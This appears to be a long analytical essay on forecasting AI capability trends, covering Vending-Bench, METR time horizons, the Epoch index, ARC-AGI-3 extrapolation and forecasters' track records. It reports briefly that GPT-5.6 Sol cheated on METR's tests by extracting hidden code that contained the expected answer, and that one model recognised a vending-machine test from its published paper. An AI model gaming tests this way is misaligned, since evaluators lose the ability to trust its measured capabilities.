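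Vending-Bench 2 has the longest usable record, about a year of results on one task. These are average final balances, mostly from Andon Labs' leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Date | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | $10,937 |
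| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |

Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the scores of the record-setting models alone. The line fits very closely and rises by $822 a month. But the record barely changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, whose scores differ by much less than their margins of error, and then rose by more than $4,000 with Astra. Anthropic's models stopped improving on the test after Opus 5.

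In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a vending-machine test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which relays posts by Andon Labs, the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Knowing about the test beforehand probably lowered its score, although such contamination normally raises scores.

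The best models have been getting better at pursuing a fixed goal over a long simulation. No comparable record exists of how well they choose goals or how much they learn as they work. Cloos and colleagues have released the software for their island, so other researchers could start such a record by giving each new model the same 30 hours and four tests.

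## Fitted trends and their forecasting record

Andon Labs fitted a straight line, one of the simplest kinds of trend, to the record scores on Vending-Bench 2. Extending the line by a year raises the projected record by about $9,900. The usual way to fit such a line is least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data points.

Before a computer can fit a trend line, the forecaster has to decide whether to include every model's score or only the records, when the line should start, and whether equal steps up the vertical axis should mean equal gains in percentage points or something else. Two people can make sensible choices and still get very different forecasts from the same published scores.

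### Turning percentages into log-odds

A rising straight line drawn through percentages will eventually pass 100. To prevent this, forecasters usually convert each score into odds (successes divided by failures) and take the natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

| Score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
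| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

On the log-odds scale, going from 1 to 10 per cent is a slightly bigger step than going from 50 to 90. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, which rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50 per cent and flattens as it approaches 100. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve to relate a model's capability to its benchmark scores.

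The curve assumes that every month of progress multiplies the odds by the same factor and that scores can range from 0 to 100 per cent. But a model that guesses on a test with four answers per question will average 25 per cent, and a perfect model will score below 100 if some of the official answers are wrong. A careful forecaster would adjust for both, but may not know how many official answers are wrong until the benchmark is nearly saturated.

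### Jumps that come from the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from smaller models alone can't predict such an ability. If most new abilities appeared this way, fitted trends would be little help in forecasting them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right is the same and independent of the others:

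| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left column rises steadily. A benchmark that gives no partial credit records only the right column, where the model seems to learn almost nothing and then improves very fast. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. When they counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

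The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with nine right digits out of ten. But a smoother measure might have given some warning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, when the same model is trained from different random starting points, the resulting models can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

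The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3, which squares an agent's action efficiency, probably exaggerates jumps too.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A trend on one benchmark stops when the benchmark saturates, and it may not carry over to the next one. In an example from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone who looked at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores, but could not have guessed that reading-comprehension scores would start rising rapidly after 2016.

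METR gets around this by measuring difficulty in human working time, which has no maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the procedure:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. The longest take many hours.
2. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. For 21 tasks they relied on estimates.
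3. They had each model try each task about eight times.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon.
5. They plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line.

The curve in step 4 is again the S-shaped one:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

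- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent.
- β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks.

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, a forecast based on the line would be off by less than two years, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings.

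An error in the rate does far more damage. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1, on which recent progress looked much faster:

| Period | Task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| From 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

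A year after a model with a 12-hour horizon, its successor would have a horizon of about 41 hours on the slowest of these trends and about 206 hours on the fastest. METR warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and its correction in March lowered the latest horizons by up to 20 per cent.

Part of the variation could come from using human time as the unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

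This probably did not produce a false acceleration, because models seem to have crossed the easy stretch earlier, when their progress was slower. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, which works out to a doubling about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, even though each doubling should have been harder. Correcting for difficulty would therefore make the recent speed-up look bigger.

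### The ceiling of the task set

The weak point in that calculation is the 12-hour figure. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly completes. If the horizon were 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months.

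Most of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 66 that take less than a minute, 157 from a broader set of software and reasoning tasks, and five in research engineering. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. In the spring, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above that unreliable.

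In June, another problem, cheating, made the measurement useless. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating. A forecaster could use these figures to support either stagnation or explosive growth, and METR doesn't consider any of them a reliable measure of what the model can do.

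METR has since relied less on the old set. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

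### What a longer horizon leaves out

Nearly all of the original tasks come with a stated goal. Lee describes them as well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas goals in a workplace can be unclear and may change along the way. A few tasks do require some inference. In one, which takes a person 56 minutes, the model has to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, but the instructions still specify that it should produce a conversion script. The horizon is therefore good evidence about how long a model can work towards a stated goal, but poor evidence about whether it can infer or choose one.

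In its newer tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which involves deciding what is worth measuring. Its staff judged none of the designs useful. This provides a little evidence about how well models make such choices, but a single result on one kind of task doesn't show whether they are improving.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether models were improving at different rates on tidy and messy tasks. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This mildly supports the forecasters' argument. However, Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. Software scores all the tasks,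 none involves other agents, and mistakes have consequences in only a few, so "messy" here means messy relative to the rest of the set.

The required success rate affects the trend less than Gary Marcus suggests in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, where he objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He is right that it is weak evidence of reliability. But in Kwa and colleagues' data, the horizon for 80 per cent success, though only a fourth to a sixth as long as the horizon for 50 per cent, doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord calculates that if the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter as long, models need two more doublings, or 14 months at the old rate, to reach 80 per cent success on tasks they now complete half the time.

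Very high reliability would take much longer. If an agent has the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, as in the half-life model Ord explores, the length of task it completes 99 per cent of the time is only about a seventieth of its 50 per cent horizon. That length would have to double about six times to reach the current 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure success rates that high.

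### Two other long series

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores, with a break in April 2024. The best scores rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after it. In a newer fit that starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI found a rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

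Because benchmarks differ in slope, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of success by about 19 on ARC-AGI but only by about 3 on WeirdML.

Single scores on the index are uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 a score of 156.2, with an interval from 153.7 to 163.8. That interval is about 10 points wide, which equals more than eight months of progress at the current rate. One new model's score therefore isn't enough to conclude that the trend has changed.

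Anthropic's own version of the index does suggest that improvement has sped up. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the rate of improvement was otherwise unchanged.

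In late 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of series. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company has long tracked how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Log-perplexity is the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Converting it back gives a kind of average probability for the right token (assuming natural logarithms, which are usual here):

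| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

This measure avoids several problems with benchmarks because it gives partial credit on every token and because OpenAI tests on internal code that it keeps out of training. The plot shows a steep improvement in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

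But the series missed most of the recent progress. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The Epoch index rose by more than 20 points over roughly the same period. Much of that improvement came from reasoning before an answer, which perplexity doesn't measure. The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which changed with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide an improvement if OpenAI didn't correct for it. Zvi reports that Toby Ord suspects some kind of measurement artefact, but Zvi doubts it.

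Comparing companies is even harder. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, using OpenAI's test data and the same tokens. But according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief warned that scores from different developers are not normally comparable.

Even if a perfectly smooth curve let a forecaster predict next year's perplexity exactly, the forecaster might still not know whether the model will be any better at inferring goals in an unfamiliar game. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68.

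### Extending the line on ARC-AGI-3

Of these series, only ARC-AGI-3 directly tests goal inference. By 1 May 2026, no model had beaten the best launch score of 0.50 per cent, so a line through the record scores was flat and implied 0.50 per cent for September.

On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent. Its odds of success had gone from 1 in 199 at launch on 25 March to about 1 in 12, a 17-fold rise in 106 days, or a doubling every 26 days. Eight weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the odds should have grown by another factor of about 4.4, which gives a score of 27 per cent. Here is what that log-odds line and two others through the same two points imply:

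| What grows at a constant rate | Early September | 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12% | 20% |
| Odds of success | 27% | 90% |
| The score itself, by a constant factor | 33% | Impossible, since it passes 100% in October |

Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, so all three lines were far too low. The log-odds line would not have reached that score until late October.

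One more data point, available 15 days later, would have turned a badly wrong forecast into a nearly right one. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July, and a log-odds line from launch to that score gives about 66 per cent for early September, very close to the actual result. Yet the extra score would have taught the forecaster nothing about how models solve the games. A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so the fit gives no indication of how wrong the line might be.

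Alberto Romero wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July that extending the line on the chart, "the way the AI guys like to do", implied saturation by the end of the year. The log-odds line roughly matches this forecast, reaching 90 per cent on 31 December. Astra reached 99.9 per cent in September, nearly four months earlier than he forecast, using the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. On the Standard harness, the best score in November was 81.2 per cent, above the 69 per cent on the log-odds line but still short of saturation.

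The flat line fitted in May failed because scores near zero carry almost no information about how close a model is to succeeding. The July line did better because scores had started to rise, but it still missed by 36 percentage points. Romero's forecast was the closest and used the least arithmetic. Unlike the fitted lines, it took into account that models had saturated both earlier ARC benchmarks after a slow start.

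### Testing extrapolation on results held back

To test extrapolation more fairly, researchers repeatedly fit a trend to older or smaller models, use it to predict the performance of newer or larger ones, and measure the errors. David Owen did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using training computation instead of dates. When he predicted the performance of models trained with ten times more computation, his average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

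The errors are smaller for the overall score because overestimates on some tasks partly cancel out underestimates on others. Forecasting a single benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 is more like forecasting one of Owen's individual tasks. It's harder, though, because Owen knew how much computation each model had used, while someone forecasting next year's score has to guess that as well.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues tested several forecasting methods on 38 models, then predicted that the best agents would solve 87 per cent of SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best published scores at that point were about 81 per cent, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. Some of the shortfall may have come from the benchmark's faulty checks.

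The long-run time-horizon trend erred in the other direction. A doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives just under 5 hours for February 2026, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a faster trend to models from 2024, and its doubling every 143 days gives nearly 8 hours. Both forecasts fall at or inside the edge of METR's very wide interval, so neither clearly failed, but the faster one was closer to the estimate.

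Kwa and colleagues also tested their trend backwards by fitting a line to the models of 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks. This line agreed with the trend since 2019. The result supports the past trend, but a trend can fit earlier data well and still break later. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's line to tasks that take a person a working year. It also fits the trend to older models and compares it with newer ones, but says this cannot validate the future path. Its published uncertainty bands reflect only which models went into the fit, not uncertainty about METR's tasks, so the true range must be wider.

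### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters can use information that a fitted line leaves out, such as news of a new method. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks for June 2022. They underestimated progress on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where their forecasts were worst. But they overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the system.

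In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record on other questions. By 2025, the answers to several of its questions about AI benchmarks were known. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the experts about 25 per cent. Both groups also expected AI to take years longer than it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

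*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes the same mistake in 2026. At the start of the year, its author extrapolated METR's trend, allowing for some acceleration, and predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of December, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be less than 15 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by spring Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 or more.

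| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| Experts, Olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 | Too late |
| Superforecasters, Olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 | Too late |
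| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | About 81% | Slightly too high |
| *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, horizon at end of 2026 | 24 hours | At least 16 hours by spring | Probably too low |

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, and their largest errors were all underestimates in mathematics and programming, where a program can usually check the answer and developers can train on that signal. The altered images are a useful exception, though only a single result, because they test how well a system handles inputs designed to defeat its training, which is closer to adaptation than an exam is.

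Forecasts about AI's effects outside benchmarks have a more mixed record. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described a path to superhuman AI within a few years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which Zvi describes as several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. *AI 2027* may therefore have underestimated the pace of AI research in 2026. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

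In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts still overestimate what AI can do in real work. He compared forecasts of the 80 per cent time horizon with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. Horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October.

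His comparison mixes two kinds of error. A forecast can be wrong about METR's tasks, or it can be right about them but misleading about work, where goals are vaguer and nobody has written an automatic check. Staff also choose which jobs to give an agent, which could make the measured horizon too long or too short. Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence that the time horizon doesn't directly measure what agents can do in an office.

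Metaculus is a site that combines forecasts from the public. Its median date for the first general AI system moved from 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, while all these scores were rising. It is too early to know whether either date is right. The question's conditions explain some of the caution. The system must, among other things, assemble a model car from its instructions, and an AI can set records in coding and mathematics without being able to do that.

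## Reasons to expect the trend to continue or break

The forecasting record for AI is only a few years long, but other technologies have records going back decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and polystyrene, to test whether past improvement predicts future improvement. For each point in the past, they forecast later costs using only the six years of data up to then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, some for 20 years ahead.

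### The case for extending the line

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so one bad year puts all the later years behind, whereas an ordinary fitted line assumes that the cost will return to the line. To make a forecast, you take the latest value and add the average past change once for every year ahead. The variance of the error, meaning its expected square, is:

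error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

- t is the number of years ahead.
- m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.
- K is the typical size of a yearly shock.

The t inside the brackets comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The t²/m comes from misjudging the drift, because a mistake in the yearly rate is repeated in every year of the forecast. For a forecast three years ahead from seven yearly changes, the bracket is 3 + 9/7, or about 4.29, so the typical error is about twice the size of a yearly shock. Estimating K from so little data multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.5 here. That raises 4.29 to 6.43 and the typical error to about 2.5 yearly shocks.

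Suppose a capability index has risen by an average of 14 points a year for seven years, and the yearly gains typically differ from that average by 4 points. The forecast for the next three years is a gain of 42 points, with a typical error of about 10. If the model is right, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that progress slows to half its past rate or less. Farmer and Lafond found that real squared errors were about twice as large as this simple model predicts, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Doubling the squared error raises the chance of such a slowdown to about 6 per cent.

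Farmer and Lafond's forecasts are a strong argument for expecting a trend to continue, even without a theory of why the technology improves. Some of the technologies' trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts overall. The forecasts also got better when they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the rates of improvement were fairly stable. Someone who knows only that AI has improved for seven years, about the length of METR's time-horizon record, should therefore expect it to keep improving at about the same pace.

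AI scores fit the model less well than costs do. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar per watt of solar capacity means the same thing every year. Farmer and Lafond call the lack of such constant units a ubiquitous problem and cite television sets, which got much better while their prices fell. The problem is worse in AI, where researchers replace the tests every few years and revising a set of tasks can change the measured rate of progress, as it did for METR.

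Costs can rise as well as fall, so cost data show how large the shocks are. A record of the best AI score so far can never fall, so it hides bad years and makes K, the size of the shocks, look too small. Most AI records are also very short. The formula needs more than three yearly changes, since at m = 3 it divides by zero, and ARC-AGI-3 has existed for less than a year.

Knowing what drives a trend might make up for a short record. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product the world has made so far. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. We would expect this if production usually grows steadily, because we then can't tell from past data whether time or production matters. The choice between the two forecasts becomes important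 when an input stops growing at its usual rate.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast AI's main inputs have grown. Tom's Hardware reports spending plans in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), and Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres gives a figure for power.

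| Input | Recent growth or size | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training a leading model | 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, with little public data after 2024 | Budgets and the supply of chips |
| Total capacity of AI chips | About 3.3 times a year | Manufacturing and power |
| Investment by four large technology companies | About $725 billion planned for 2026, up 77 per cent | Revenue and investors' patience |
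| Power | About 946 megawatts at the largest operating AI data centre | Electricity supply and local opposition |
| Staff at leading developers | 2 to 3 times a year, 2023 to 2025 | The number of skilled researchers |

Spending on specialist data is harder to measure because developers publish almost nothing about it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that the companies supplying this data take in billions of dollars a year and will soon take in tens of billions.

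Some of these rates can't last long. If investment kept growing by 77 per cent a year, the four companies would spend about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of US GDP. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computation would affect METR's time horizons. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that researchers need computation to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If computation grew half as fast, both sources of progress would slow down and the horizon would also grow half as fast, so a doubling time of seven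 months would become 14 months.

They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which computation grows at about the usual rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this projection, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The second delay is longer because more of the progress towards that goal falls in the slow period.

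Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training computation but use the same algorithms. Horizons rose with computation at a roughly constant rate across about four orders of magnitude, though they levelled off slightly at the top. The link looks weaker in METR's later data, because horizons have grown much faster since 2024 and growth in computation doesn't appear to have sped up to match. The move to reasoning models probably explains much of the difference. The theory is therefore better for estimating how much a slowdown in the growth of computation would slow the growth of horizons than for predicting the effect of a new method.

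### Why Toby Ord expects slower progress from 2027

In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his reasons is that steady progress has needed exponentially growing inputs. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation. If computation grows 4.5-fold each year, a million-fold increase takes about nine years.

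The figure depends on which scaling law you use. Under the Chinchilla law, some error is impossible to remove, and halving the rest would take about 90 times as much computation, or three years of growth. Under either law, slower growth in computation would slow the fall in error.

Ord also thinks the rapid growth in computation for reinforcement learning is temporary. Reinforcement learning began with far less computation than pre-training, so developers could scale it up very quickly without adding much to their total budget. He estimated that they could still increase it about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the whole budget. Letting models reason for longer also raises scores, but the developer or customer pays for that reasoning every time someone uses the model.

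Ord's last reason, the most relevant to adaptive learning, is that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that a program can check and that companies care about enough to train. Benchmarks tend to measure the same skills, so he thinks they have become less representative of what models can do at other tasks. If he is right, a slowdown in general ability could begin before it shows up in the scores.

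The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts the turning point slightly later. It argues that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that developers will run out of natural text around the same time. Progress comparable to the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

One answer to these arguments is that developers can get more from computation even when budgets stay flat. If each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, and hardware gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, developers could do ten times as much with the same budget every 1.6 years. But if algorithmic gains depend on training ever larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for much of the past progress, those gains would slow as budget growth slows.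 How much they depend on larger models is probably the most important disagreement about the inputs, and it's hard to settle while computation and algorithms keep improving together.

No slowdown was visible by the end of 2026, but Ord didn't expect much of one that year, so his forecast can't be judged until 2027's results are in.

### Whether an ingredient is missing

Some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think the same inputs won't be enough, however fast they grow. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

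Dwarkesh Patel gives some of the evidence for this view in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world count as training. A person can also learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

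He doesn't think this will stop AI from becoming more useful. A company can train a model very inefficiently on common office tasks and still make money, because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. If he is right, scores and revenue could rise for years even if the systems aren't getting better at learning.

The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the objection that current models lack the means to adapt, because such models learned new games efficiently. But they could still lack something needed to learn over many months, pick up a physical skill from a few hours of practice, or choose worthwhile goals, since the games don't test these abilities.

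People who expect the trend to continue reply that new methods have arrived when older ones stalled. Reasoning models kept progress going while OpenAI's pre-training measure was nearly flat, and they raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 after years of slow progress. Zvi notes that pre-training started improving again with GPT-5.3.

It's unclear how new these methods are. *Slowdown After 2028* reports signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the pre-trained model already had. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI similarly describes most current techniques as harnessing the intelligence that comes from pre-training, though he concludes, more optimistically, that better pre-training will give them more intelligence to harness.

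Even if each method was a real breakthrough, nobody knows when the next one will come. If breakthroughs arrive at random, once every three years on average, the chance of waiting more than three years for the next one is about 37 per cent, and more than five years about 19 per cent. If the average is six years, those chances rise to 61 and 43 per cent. We can't tell which average is right, because there have been only a handful of breakthroughs and people disagree about what counts as one. The past rate of progress already includes the effects of breakthroughs, so anyone who extends a long trend is assuming that they will keep arriving about as often as before.

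### How the choice of tests affects the record

A record of rising scores could also come from the way researchers choose tests. They have little reason to publish a benchmark that models already solve, so scores usually start low. A benchmark that looks impossible attracts few developers, so researchers favour problems that seem hard but solvable. Once models solve a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one. Nearly every well-known benchmark will then show a rise, even if AI hasn't improved in many other abilities.

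AI progress can look broader than it is if researchers lose interest in tests on which scores don't improve. For example, suppose there are 20 abilities with one test each, and over five years models go from 10 to 90 per cent on ten of the tests but stay at 5 per cent on the others. A reader five years later might find only the ten rising charts and conclude that AI is improving at everything.

Farmer and Lafond's data show the same kind of selection. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole period wasn't statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They disclosed this, and it made sense for a study of improving technologies. But a forecaster halfway through one of those records couldn't have known whether the technology would end up among the 53. So the success of their method is weaker evidence that AI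 will keep improving than it first appears.

The best reply to the objection about selection comes from tests for which people published their expectations before the results were known, because those tests can't have been chosen for their rising scores. Models did better than expected on most of the benchmark questions that forecasters answered in advance. For ARC-AGI-3, François Chollet said in advance what rapid progress would mean, and the ARC Prize Foundation expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines. Selection can't easily explain why scores rose faster than forecasters and designers expected, though it can explain why most of the charts go up.

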